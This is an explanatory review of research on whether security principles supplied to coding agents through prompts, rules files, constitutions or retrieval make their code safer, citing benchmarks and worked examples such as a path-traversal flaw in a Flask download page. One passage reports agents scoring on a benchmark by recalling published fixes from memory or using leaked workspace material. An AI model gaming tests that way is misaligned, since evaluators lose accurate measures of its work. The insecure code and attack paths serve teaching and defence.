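# Can written principles supplied at inference time reliably change how coding agents behave?

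## Coding agents, the flaws in their code, and the ways to change it

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. The model only produces text; a surrounding program, the harness, executes the commands in that text and returns the results to the model. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the open-source SWE-agent all work this way. Many of their users describe the software they want in plain language and barely read the resulting code, a practice called vibe coding. These users quickly notice when a feature fails, but they are much less likely to notice when a working feature would let a stranger read private files on the server. Agents often write code with security flaws like this.

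The two broad remedies for insecure code are to give the agent written principles while it works and to train secure habits into the model beforehand. Companies that build language models face a similar choice on a larger scale when they decide how much of a model's character to describe in a document and how much to instil in training. Code is a convenient place to study this choice because a given attack on a program either succeeds or fails.

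### From a request to a patch

Suppose a company's web application keeps monthly reports in a folder, and a developer asks a coding agent to add a download page that takes a report's name from the URL and sends back the file. That request is the task prompt. The model also receives the system prompt, written by the agent's maker, and the rules file, both of which come before the request. The rules file, typically AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is written by the project's developers and kept with their code, and the agent loads it at the start of each session. Some setups also add retrieved documents, which are passages that a search program picks from a larger collection, perhaps a page of guidance on file handling, and places beside the request. Principles included in the context for every task are called prompt-time guidance, while those a search selects for a particular task are called retrieval-time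 guidance.

The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next step. It grows as the agent works, so by the end the rules may be a few lines among thousands. The agent lists the project's folders, opens the file that defines the existing pages and looks for other code that sends files, which adds all of that text to the context. It then writes a function, runs the project's tests, fixes an error about a missing import and runs the tests again. When they pass, it stops and hands over a patch, a list of lines added and removed, which the developer accepts or rejects.

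Fine-tuning acts before any of this, through further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model can learn by imitating good examples, from preferences between answers, or through reinforcement learning, in which it makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several coding agents whose makers used test results as that reward, and notes that little of this effort has gone into security. A fine-tuned model writes different code given the same context, but its users cannot directly edit what it learned, as anyone on the project can edit the rules file.

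### One flaw and its two tests

A first version of the download page, in Python with the Flask web framework, might look like this:

```python
@app.get("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args["name"]
    return send_file("/srv/reports/" + name)
```

A visitor who asks for `may.pdf` gets the May report. But two dots in a file path mean "the folder above", so a visitor who asks for `../../etc/passwd` makes the server climb out of the reports folder and send a system file that lists user accounts. This is path traversal, number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered catalogue of types of software weakness. A CWE entry describes a type, and a vulnerability is an instance in a particular program that an attacker can use. Here the fix takes one line:

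```python
    return send_from_directory("/srv/reports", name)
```

That Flask function refuses any path that leads outside the folder.

A functional test for the page puts `may.pdf` in the folder, requests it and checks that the same bytes come back. Both versions pass. A security test runs the code and checks whether a specific attack succeeds. Here, it puts a file containing a secret word just outside the folder, requests it as `../secret.txt`, and checks that the word does not appear in the response. Only the second version passes this test.

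Real models produce both versions. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven AI tools a nearly identical request, for a page that serves images by name. The request did not mention security. Google's Gemini returned code that opened whatever path the visitor supplied, while IBM's watsonx used `send_from_directory`. The paper uses a ten-point severity scale, on which path traversal scores 7.5 (high) and hard-coded passwords score 9.8.

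### Counting working code and secure code

Three measures recur in this field. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts whose code passes the functional tests. Secure-pass@1 is the share whose code passes both the functional and the security tests. The third measure is secure-pass@1 divided by pass@1, which gives the share of working code that also passes the security tests.

The "1" comes from a more general formula, which Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, apply to both kinds of test. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them work, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn at random works is

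pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n. Secure-pass@k has the same form, with c replaced by the number of attempts that pass both suites. Researchers then average over tasks. Most of them report k = 1, on the ground that a vibe coder takes the first thing that works.

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks. Sixty attempts pass the functional tests, and 15 of those also pass the security tests, leaving 45 that work but can be attacked. Pass@1 is 60%, secure-pass@1 is 15%, and the secure share of working code is 15/60, or 25%.

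A security score deserves very little trust without a functional score beside it, because code that does not work can still pass security tests. A download page that answers every request with "not found" is useless, but it passes the security test because it never leaks the secret word. Suppose 30 of the 40 attempts that do not work pass the security tests in this way. Counted on security tests alone, the model would score 45%, three times its secure-pass@1. In Python, Patir and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed the security tests on 34.5% of tasks but passed both the security and functional tests on only 14.8%.

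Much of the older literature relies on static analyzers, programs that flag suspected weaknesses by reading code without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, traces whether text from a visitor can reach a dangerous operation such as opening a file. An analyzer and a security test can disagree in either direction. If the agent writes its own function to check the file name, the analyzer may fail to recognise the check and flag safe code. It can also miss real weaknesses. CodeQL's queries found no instances of six of the twelve CWE types that Morkonda and colleagues studied, and the researchers used GPT-4o to look for those six. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a re-evaluation in which static analyzers overstated security by 7 to 21 times and between 37 and 60% of the outputs that counted as secure did not work.

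Security tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought to include. If the agent protects the download page by deleting every `../` from the name, the code passes the test above. But an attacker who asks for `....//secret.txt` still gets the file, because deleting the inner `../` leaves a new one behind. Partial defences like this are common. When Patir and colleagues audited failures in input handling, nine of ten programs contained a guard that looked reasonable but missed the actual attack. Tests can also miss a flaw if they check only what a program returns. In one of their examples, two programs both return nothing when given an unsafe path, but one tries to open the file first and the other rejects the path without trying. Only a trace of the execution shows the difference. So secure-pass@1 is best read as an upper bound on how much of the code is safe, at least where the tests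 accept unusual but sound defences.

### From Copilot to the current agents

Accounts of security flaws in AI-generated code usually begin with a 2021 study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues. They prompted GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, to finish C and Python programs in situations prone to high-risk weaknesses. Kadam recounts that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues ran no functional tests, so the other 60% may include many programs that lacked vulnerabilities only because they didn't work.

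*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) ran functional tests and real exploits against the same model-written programs. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 web frameworks in six languages, and each is to write the back end of a web application, the part that runs on the server. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of the back ends working, and on average exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. That suggests a secure-pass@1 of around 30% for o1. Models had improved substantially by Kadam's rerun in October 2026, when three closed frontier models reached 56 to 59% and the leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, reached 40 to 52%.

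Progress has been slower on SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from the history of real Python projects. They looked for commits (recorded changes) that fixed a vulnerability. For each one, they took the version just before the fix, deleted the vulnerable feature and some code around it, and had an agent write a feature request from the deleted lines without mentioning security. The project's existing tests became the functional tests, and the tests added with the fix became the security tests. They kept a task only if the version missing the feature failed both suites, the vulnerable original passed only the functional tests, and the fixed version passed everything. People then checked that the security tests did not require one particular implementation. The benchmark has 186 tasks from 100 projects, covering 79 CWE types, in codebases that average 236,000 lines.

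Because of this construction, human programmers had already got every one of these features wrong once. A low score therefore does not show that agents code less safely than people. It also cannot be used to estimate the rate of flaws across all features, because most are less error-prone.

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code on 57.0% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 11.8%. Telling it which weakness to avoid raised the second figure only to 15.1%. One failure was in the password-checking function of Django, a popular web framework. The safe version performs a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately, which a developer testing the login page by hand would not notice, but an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies.

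A model that solves fewer tasks can still have a higher share of secure solutions. Under SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 18.3% of tasks, but more than a third of its working solutions were secure, compared with about a fifth of Claude 4 Sonnet's. To check whether Gemini had only solved easier tasks, Zhao and colleagues compared four models on just the tasks that all of them had solved. Averaged across harnesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro's secure share was still higher, at 30.4% against Claude 4 Sonnet's 18.3%.

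Newer agents produce working code far more often, and their scores for secure code have risen from a low base. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs a leaderboard called the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which uses an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. It had scored 21 combinations of harness and model by the end of May 2026. Two of them, both using Cursor, tied for the most working code at 84.9%. Cursor's code was both working and secure on 24.0% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and on 11.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* puts the uncertainty at two to three points, so small differences between scores mean little. Some scores also needed correction because, as Compagna (2026) found in *Recall, Not Reasoning*, agents had reproduced the project's published repair from memory or picked up leaked material in the workspace. The gap between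 working and secure code remained after the re-evaluation. In a later snapshot, reported in Uvik's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the best secure score is 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5.

In Kadam's own SusVibes runs from October 2026, pass@1 exceeded secure-pass@1 by 38 to 44 points for every frontier model, closed or open-weight. This means that on about four in ten tasks, the agent wrote working code that an attacker could exploit.

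A second, broader benchmark from the same month had similar results. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven languages. For each vulnerability, agents had to write a single function, a whole file and a larger part of the project. Six frontier agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%.

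| Measured by | Agent and model | Works | Works and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 36% |
| Endor Labs | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Endor Labs | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Wu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |

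The three task sets differ, so the rows do not form a single ranking. Still, the values in the last column have changed much less than those in the "works" column.

One attempt that Wu and colleagues traced step by step illustrates how this happens. The agent, running the model Kimi-K3, had to rebuild a Java file that imports archives of data written in YAML, a text format for structured data. It read eleven other files for context, wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and wrote its own test, which it extended from 27 to 33 checks after finding a bug with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The YAML reader it had chosen lets an uploaded file specify any Java class for the program to create, which gives an attacker a way in. The agent worked diligently, but none of that work addressed hostile uploads. Two other agents chose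 the safe reader from the same library.

The agents' success rate depended heavily on the type of weakness. Pooled over the six agents, code was working and secure on 34.3% of the memory-safety tasks, where the defence is often a bounds check that careful programmers write anyway. The figure was 0.7% on tasks where the danger was revealing information to the wrong person. In those tasks, neither the surrounding code nor the specification established which data a response may reveal. A written rule would presumably help most there, provided somebody knows to write it.

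Benchmark tasks are chosen for their security risk, so it helps to look also at software that people have put online. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined such applications and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. About two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were rated critical or high severity.

### What developers already write down

Many developers write rules for their agents. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 GitHub repositories, including project-wide rules files and skills, which are instruction files for one kind of task. Using two language models as classifiers, with human checks, they looked for statements that match one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and found them in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of repositories. Some of these statements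 are only loosely about ethics. The principles include privacy protection and security as well as reliability and safety, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a matching line may just be good engineering practice.

The statements are mostly concrete orders. Accountability becomes a requirement to get human approval before acting, transparency becomes an instruction to report honestly on the work done, and fairness becomes accessibility and translation. The statements protect the developers and maintainers close to the agent far more often than the users of the finished software, who are the people a path traversal flaw would expose. An earlier study that Gao and colleagues cite found that rules files focus more on how to build and run the project than on security. Nobody in either line of work has tested whether the agents comply.

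A team that wants a safe download page can most easily write the rule in the prompt or the rules file and leave the model to apply it. Those who doubt that the model will apply a general rule to the right line of code would instead retrieve guidance specific to the task, such as guidance on file paths when the task involves them, ideally with an example in the project's own framework. The model's maker can also train the model to write safer code. *SecureVibe* (2026), for example, is a training recipe that teaches agents to plan and test for security requirements that the request leaves out.

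## The case for writing the security rule into the prompt

People who favour writing the rule into the prompt believe that the model can already build the safe download page, and that it builds the unsafe one because the request never mentions attackers. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, calls this a specification failure, in which the model leaves out a defence that the task requires but the prompt does not mention. In a capability failure, the model could not write the defence even if asked. Benchmark scores usually don't separate the two, but a sentence in the prompt can fix only a specification failure.

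Some evidence suggests that specification failures are common. Farinha notes that in BaxBench's published results, the secure-pass@1 of Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 56.1% to 68.6% when the prompt names the weaknesses that the tests check. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked three agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had just written. On average, the agents identified the specific bug in 69.9% of the reviews.

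The rest of the case is practical. A paragraph takes little time to write, everyone on the project can read it, and the team can change it the same day somebody finds a gap. It can be used with closed models, whose weights only the maker can alter, and a team that moves from Claude Code to Codex can take it along. These advantages matter little, however, if the paragraph has only a small effect or works with only one agent.

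### One paragraph and 400 applications

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, measured both. Andročec wrote specifications for 100 web applications and froze them before generating any code. The applications ranged from single-purpose tools, such as a page that greets visitors by name, to platforms with several user roles. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with a fixed security paragraph added at the end.

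The paragraph tells the agent to apply the best practices of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks. It also requires specific measures, including hashing passwords with bcrypt or Argon2, keeping user input out of database commands, letting users act only on their own data, setting secure session cookies and security headers, and reading secrets from environment variables instead of writing them into the code.

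Andročec ran the same scanners on all 400 applications. Some scanners read the code and the list of outside packages that each application installs, and others sent requests to the running application. After Andročec set aside likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained, or about 17 per application.

With the paragraph, the average number of findings fell from 20.2 to 13.2 for Claude Code and from 20.0 to 13.8 for Codex. After adjustment for agent, complexity and programming language, applications built with the paragraph had 65% as many findings as those built without it (rate ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71). The paragraph helped the two agents about equally, so this kind of text seems to carry over from one agent to another.

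Most of the reduction concerned missing security headers, cookie settings and error messages that reveal too much. The number of these problems stays fairly fixed as an application grows, which may explain why the paragraph cut findings by about 40% in the simpler applications but only 26 to 30% in the more complex ones. The data do not firmly establish that difference.

The paragraph also made the applications bigger, raising the average number of declared dependencies from about 3 to more than 6. This happened because the paragraph prescribes mechanisms such as password hashing and session cookies, and the agents often treated these as features to build. Of the 46 specifications for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript on servers, 20 described applications with no users or accounts. Andročec could compare 38 pairs of applications built from those 20 specifications. Of the 38 applications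 built with the paragraph, 36 declared a login or session package anyway, compared with 17 of the 38 built without it.

Extra packages bring their own known vulnerabilities. High-severity findings in the code that the agents wrote fell from 103 to 54, but high-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, so the total went up. The number of warnings per package stayed about the same. All the warnings from newly added packages traced back to three packages that each pull in tools for compiling code during installation. Other packages do the same jobs without those tools. The 12 applications that used only such alternatives had no high-severity package warnings, while the other 67 averaged 5.1 each. Andročec noticed this pattern after the fact, and in only a small number of applications, but it suggests that the paragraph could easily be improved by naming the libraries as well as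 the measures.

A third fewer findings does not mean a third fewer ways to break in, because nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the findings, and a missing header counts the same as a flaw that would let someone steal the database. Scanners can also miss differences that matter. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared C++ programs from three open-weight models with human solutions to the same contest problems. A common static analyzer flagged 33 to 46% of each model's programs and 45% of the human ones, which makes them look equally safe. But when the researchers ran the programs with tools that detect memory and arithmetic errors, 9.3% of the models' programs triggered an error, compared with 2.6% of the human ones.

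Andročec's scanners included some live attacks, but about half of the findings came from a passive scan, which only inspects ordinary responses. Andročec checked whether each application started but not whether its features worked, so the experiment can't be used to calculate secure-pass@1. It also had no placebo, such as a paragraph of the same length about accessibility. That might have made the agents more careful too, although it is hard to see why they would then have added so many security headers.

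### A constitution for a banking application

In *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development*, Marri (2026) turns the security paragraph into a managed document called a constitution, which the model receives as text while it works. The name alludes to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, but Marri's method involves no training.

Marri's example constitution, for a banking application, has 15 principles. Each has an identifier, a CWE number, a level of obligation (MUST, SHOULD or MAY), the constraint, a pattern for satisfying it and a reason. Principle SEC-002 addresses SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query through an input field. It requires the code to pass user input to the database separately from the query, or to use a library that does so. The developer then writes a specification for each feature, a plan for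 building it and a list of tasks small enough to hand to the model, all within the constitution's limits.

A table called the compliance traceability matrix links each principle to the code that implements it. The row for password hashing lists lines 14 to 24 of `core/security.py` and the technique used, bcrypt with a cost factor of 12. Auditors can use the table to find where a rule is implemented, and developers can check which rule applies to code they are about to edit. Marri mapped 47 such locations. However, the matrix only records where someone tried to satisfy a principle, and the code there may still be vulnerable to attack.

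To test the method, one developer built the banking application twice with Claude, once with the constitution and once without it. Static analyzers and manual review found 3 CWE violations in the version with the constitution and 11 in the other, the 73% reduction that Marri reports. That percentage reflects a difference of eight violations in one project. The developer had security training and knew which version was supposed to be safer, and whichever version was built second benefited from the work on the first.

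Marri's examples also suggest that the constitution did not achieve the reduction alone. Claude was given the constitution but still wrote a query open to SQL injection, put customers' passwords in a log, and let any logged-in customer read any account. A validation step caught these flaws, and Claude rewrote the code after a new prompt cited the violated principle. The 73% reduction therefore reflects both the written rules and a check on whether Claude followed them.

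The corrected account lookup raises one error if an account does not exist and a different error if it belongs to someone else. Unless another part of the application replaces both with the same error, an attacker can still find out which account numbers are real.

The length of the constitution also seems to have mattered. Marri reports 78% compliance when the model received all 15 principles and 96% when it received only the three to five relevant to the request, but does not give the number of requests behind those percentages. If the pattern is real, a team that keeps adding rules to its prompt will eventually make the earlier ones less effective.

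### Reminders on other tasks

Earlier research on security prompts is divided. According to Andročec, Tony and colleagues found that refining the prompt substantially reduced the reported weaknesses in Python code from GPT models. Kharma and colleagues tested five models in four languages and found that prompting changed the mix of weaknesses but did not significantly reduce their number. Both teams studied snippets, which contain few cookie settings or headers to improve.

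In early 2025, Vero and colleagues used BaxBench to test a generic security reminder on complete back ends. According to Andročec, the reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but not other models.

A newer test by Sun and colleagues is more favourable. They added BaxBench's reminder, "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities", to 96 similar back-end tasks. The reminder substantially raised the share of back ends that passed every functional test and withstood every exploit for all three agents tested, which ran GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the best evidence for a plain reminder, because code had to both work and survive real attacks to count.

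The reminder was less reliable when agents had flawed code to imitate. Sun and colleagues removed security-critical passages from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write them again, after making similar code elsewhere in the project either safe or unsafe. Without a reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe and in only 42% when it was unsafe. With the reminder, the figures were 100% and 68%. So one sentence prevented many of the copied flaws, but about a third of the attempts beside unsafe code still failed. (Here the code only had to compile and resist one known attack, a weaker requirement than for the back ends.)

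Written instructions can also do harm. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's existing structure and style, all five agents in the C and C++ tests did worse when working alongside unsafe code. Many rules files probably contain a similar instruction, for good reasons unrelated to security.

In *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five written guidelines drawn from OWASP's advice and the types of weakness in their benchmark. The tasks were 105 Java functions from real projects. Across five models, the guidelines brought no significant overall improvement. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 produced more code that both worked and was secure, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass@1 fell from 16.2% to 9.5%. That is a drop from 17 functions to 10, so chance may account for part of it. The models also wrote working code so rarely that a security instruction had little room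 to show an effect.

Small changes in wording had large effects in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. The researchers chose 70 of the vulnerabilities they had found in published applications, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. Their baseline was a short, non-expert prompt to the mid-range model GPT-5.6-Terra. They then changed one thing at a time and ran each of the eight versions three times per vulnerability, for a total of 1,680 runs.

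| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Say that the code should be "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Install a security-hardening skill | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Use the stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |
| Use the weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% |
| Write a detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

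Adding three words about production to the prompt worked about as well as adding a whole skill file, and both worked far better than switching to the stronger model. The three words were particularly effective against flaws that arose because the request left a security rule unstated, cutting the rate of those flaws from 24.2% to 6.1%. One would expect this result if the model knew the rules and needed a reason to apply them.

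A longer prompt can produce less secure code. The detailed prompt asked for the same features in more technical terms, and the flaws returned almost twice as often. From the records of the runs, the researchers concluded that the agents followed the technical instructions more literally and relied less on their own security judgement. All these figures cover only the original flaw or one like it, so a run could still count as safe if it introduced a different vulnerability or produced a feature that did not work.

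### What the successes have in common

Written reminders have worked best on new applications, which include the 400 applications, the banking application and the standalone back ends. An agent that starts with an empty folder chooses the libraries, the cookie settings and the login scheme, and a few lines of text can influence all these choices. In an established project, earlier programmers have already made most of them, and safety may depend on one detail in one function. That may be why, on SusVibes, a hint that named the weakness to avoid helped Claude 4 Sonnet only a little. The replayed features fall in between, because agents had also written most of the surrounding code.

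Most of the successes also rest on lenient measures. Andročec counted scanner findings, Marri counted violations from analyzers and review, and the replay experiment tested for one flaw at a time. None of these counts required the code to pass functional tests. The standalone back ends did have to pass them, so that result deserves more weight than the larger percentages elsewhere. All of these experiments except the banking project gave the agent a single task, so they don't show whether an agent still follows the security rule after hours of work.

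Supporters of written rules have two answers to the null results, the first being that the models were too weak. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. The generic reminder that helped only some models on BaxBench has since helped all three newer agents on similar tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet is also an old model, so current agents may well make better use of the hint on SusVibes.

The other answer is that functional tests sometimes penalise secure code. Farinha, who wrote an open-source security manual, selected requirements from it for each of 28 BaxBench scenarios and added them to the prompt. This guidance was retrieved for each scenario, but the argument applies equally to a fixed paragraph. With Claude Opus 4.5, the secure share of working code rose from 65% to 86%. However, the number of working back ends fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure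 rose only from 17 to 18.

The added requirements broke six back ends that had worked without them, and in four of these the new code was stricter than the tests allowed. One back end required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test tried to register a user with the password `pass1`. Another would not start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplies, and most developers would not call either behavior a defect.

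The complaint is fair for those four back ends, though Farinha classified the failures after seeing the results and made only one attempt per scenario. The other two failures were ordinary programming errors. In the same experiment, another prompt listed the exact weaknesses the tests checked for. With that prompt, 27 back ends worked, and 23 of those were also secure. Claude could therefore satisfy both kinds of test when the prompt listed the right dangers. But somebody has to know those dangers before the agent writes the code, and a general security paragraph cannot list them for every task.

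## The case for retrieving principles or fitting them to the code

OWASP's list of secure coding practices has 218 entries, and one of them reads, in full, "Validate data length." An agent building the download page could accept this advice and still not know which data to check, what length to allow or where in the code to put the check. People who favour retrieval or rewriting think general principles often fail because, although they are correct, the agent still has to work out where they apply.

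On this view, the agent needs guidance that fits the code it is working on, which can come from retrieving principles or from rewriting one until the agent applies it in the right place. In a preliminary study reported in *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) found that even hand-picked OWASP entries did not measurably reduce recurring flaws, but a principle restated for the relevant class of code did.

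### From a request to a retrieved example

Retrieval starts with a collection built in advance, for example from published vulnerabilities and their fixes. When a developer asks for the download page, the system forms a query, in the simplest case from the request itself. It then scores the entries against the query and selects the highest-scoring ones.

Two kinds of scoring are common. Lexical search, usually with a formula called BM25, looks for words that the query and an entry share and gives rare words more weight. Dense search uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of a query q and an entry d is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

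cos(q, d) = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system inserts the best entry into the prompt, and the model writes the code or revises code it has already written.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) built a simple version in *SecCoder*. Their main collection held 596 secure functions in C, C++ and Python. The system searched it using the unfinished program and a description of its purpose, then pasted the single most similar function above the task. In one of their examples, the retrieved function used `safe_join`, a helper that refuses to build a path outside a given folder. The model then used `safe_join` too, which avoided a path traversal flaw.

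Zhang and colleagues tested five small code models and measured the share of valid programs in which CodeQL found no weakness. That share rose by 12 points on average, and from 70.3% to 80.4% for the largest CodeGen model. The models did about as well as before on a separate set of ordinary programming problems, but the researchers did not test the same programs for both function and security.

For the smallest CodeGen, some of the gain did not depend on which secure function the model saw. A randomly picked one raised the share from 58.2% to 67.4%, compared with 75.3% for the retrieved one, although random examples did little for the two larger versions. On average, the search ranked the first function with the right type of weakness about fifth, so the one function the model saw must sometimes have illustrated a different weakness.

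The test was also favourable, because every function in the collection related to a weakness type in the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues report a 7.2-point advantage over SVEN, which trains a small add-on to the model, but they had removed those weakness types from SVEN's training data.

### What the collection should hold

SecCoder's advantage disappeared when *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) retested the method on six newer models, with a different collection and search model. The retest used CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 94 short tasks with functional tests and CodeQL checks, so secure-pass@1 here relies on a static analyzer instead of security tests. Secure-pass@1 averaged 1.2 points lower with SecCoder than with no retrieval.

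Shi and Zhang blame the raw examples. One repaired function in their data has about 50 lines, most of which query a database. The repair changes only one line, replacing `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`. A model given the whole function may be distracted by the database code, and a search may match on that code.

Their system, RESCUE, therefore condenses its collection of 704 repairs in advance. GPT-4o summarises the repairs for each CWE type in batches of ten, then summarises the summaries until one set of guidelines remains. For the code examples, a program traces which statements influence the repaired lines or depend on them, and discards the rest. This shortens the average secure example from 91 lines to 17.

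When Shi and Zhang gave three models the raw repairs instead, secure-pass@1 fell by 10 to 11 points, and two of the three did worse than with no guidance. A team that simply loads its old security patches into a search index may therefore make its agent's code less secure.

### What to search with, and when

The request for the download page does not mention path traversal, so a search based on its wording may return other download pages instead of advice on file names. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) offers one remedy, a system called CodeGuarder that splits the request into sub-tasks and searches for security knowledge relevant to each. RESCUE has the model draft the code and explain what might go wrong with it.

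RESCUE then has several things to search with: the explanation, the draft and the library functions that the draft calls. Each produces its own ranking, and the system combines them with the formula

score(d) = Σᵢ 1 / (60 + rankᵢ(d)),

which favours entries that rank high on several lists. An entry counts on a list only if it is among the top ten and similar enough to the query. RESCUE first selects up to four CWE types in this way, then the best example within them.

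With both the distilled collection and the richer query, secure-pass@1 rose by an average of 6.3 points over the unaided models, while pass@1 fell by 2.7. Three models also gained between 4.9 and 12.6 points on CWEval, a benchmark that runs the code against hostile inputs. Across the five models with a breakdown, RESCUE's average gain was 8.7 points for the CWE types its collection covered and 3.9 for the others.

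*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) predicts security weaknesses before the model writes any code. A planner agent reads the request and lists the CWE types that might arise, with a likely cause and a short piece of vulnerable code for each. SEEK compares these with 964 real repairs attached to a map of 969 CWE types and their relations. It searches only the predicted type and its more specific subtypes, so a prediction of path traversal would not bring up advice on database queries. A second agent discards irrelevant results and can ask the planner to try once more. If nothing useful remains, the model receives the original request unchanged.

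On CodeGuard+, SEEK raised the secure-pass@1 of Google's Gemma 4 31B from 64.7% to 77.4%, while pass@1 fell from 93.6% to 89.6%. Most of that improvement did not require the map, since searching the whole collection still reached 73.4%. The four other models gained 4.5 to 8.3 points, but all four used Gemma 4 as their planner. Gadey and colleagues also report 85.2% on 23 tasks whose weakness types had no repair in the collection. They give no score without SEEK for those tasks, so the tasks may just be easier than the rest.

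*Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2026) describes SOSecure, a system that retrieves security advice after the model has written its code. It searches Stack Overflow for answers and comments that warn about similar code, then asks the model to revise its work or leave it unchanged. SOSecure uses lexical search because these warnings often concern an exact setting, such as `shell=True`, which lets a visitor's input run as a system command. Dense search often missed these details.

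The SOSecure study used 240 Python programs from real chatbot conversations, all flagged by two static analyzers. After GPT-4 revised the programs with the retrieved discussions, 96.7% of the flagged weaknesses no longer appeared, compared with 41.2% when it revised them without the discussions and 45.8% when it received only the CWE label. This is good evidence that explaining a weakness can help a model more than naming it.

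However, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn ran no systematic functional tests and checked only ten revised programs per dataset by hand, so some warnings may have disappeared because the revision removed the feature that triggered them. SOSecure also looks weaker on a broader set of tasks. In a comparison that Gadey and colleagues compiled, partly from results in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, a static detector found no problem in 66.0% of SOSecure's programs, the lowest share of the seven systems. CodeGuarder and SEEK both reached about 79%. Some discussions also recommended versions of an encryption protocol that were acceptable at the time but are now deprecated, and the revised code was only partly fixed.

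| System | What it stores | What it searches with | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCoder | Whole secure functions | The request and unfinished code | Before the code |
| RESCUE | Guidelines and trimmed repairs | A draft, its function calls and a predicted cause | Between draft and final code |
| SEEK | Repairs attached to a map of CWE types | A predicted cause and vulnerable snippet | Before the code |
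| SOSecure | Stack Overflow warnings | The finished code | After the code |

### Rewriting principles where the agent fails

All four systems draw on other people's mistakes, which may differ from those of a particular agent. PRECEPT, a system by Guo and colleagues, instead starts from published principles and rewrites them where tests show that the agent goes wrong. It does not change the model's weights.

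A principle in PRECEPT has four main parts. The statement gives the rule, the situation describes the code it applies to, the check is what must hold there, and the allowed behaviour is what must keep working. For the download page, the situation might be that a file name comes from a request. The check would be that the full path stays inside the reports folder, and the allowed behaviour would be that every ordinary report still downloads.

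Guo and colleagues write this as a formula. Code c satisfies a principle if, for every situation σ in c,

a(σ) ⇒ k(σ) ∧ v(σ).

Here a(σ) means that the principle's situation matches, k(σ) means that the check holds, and v(σ) means that the allowed behaviour still works. The agent reads the principle and judges for itself; no program evaluates the formula.

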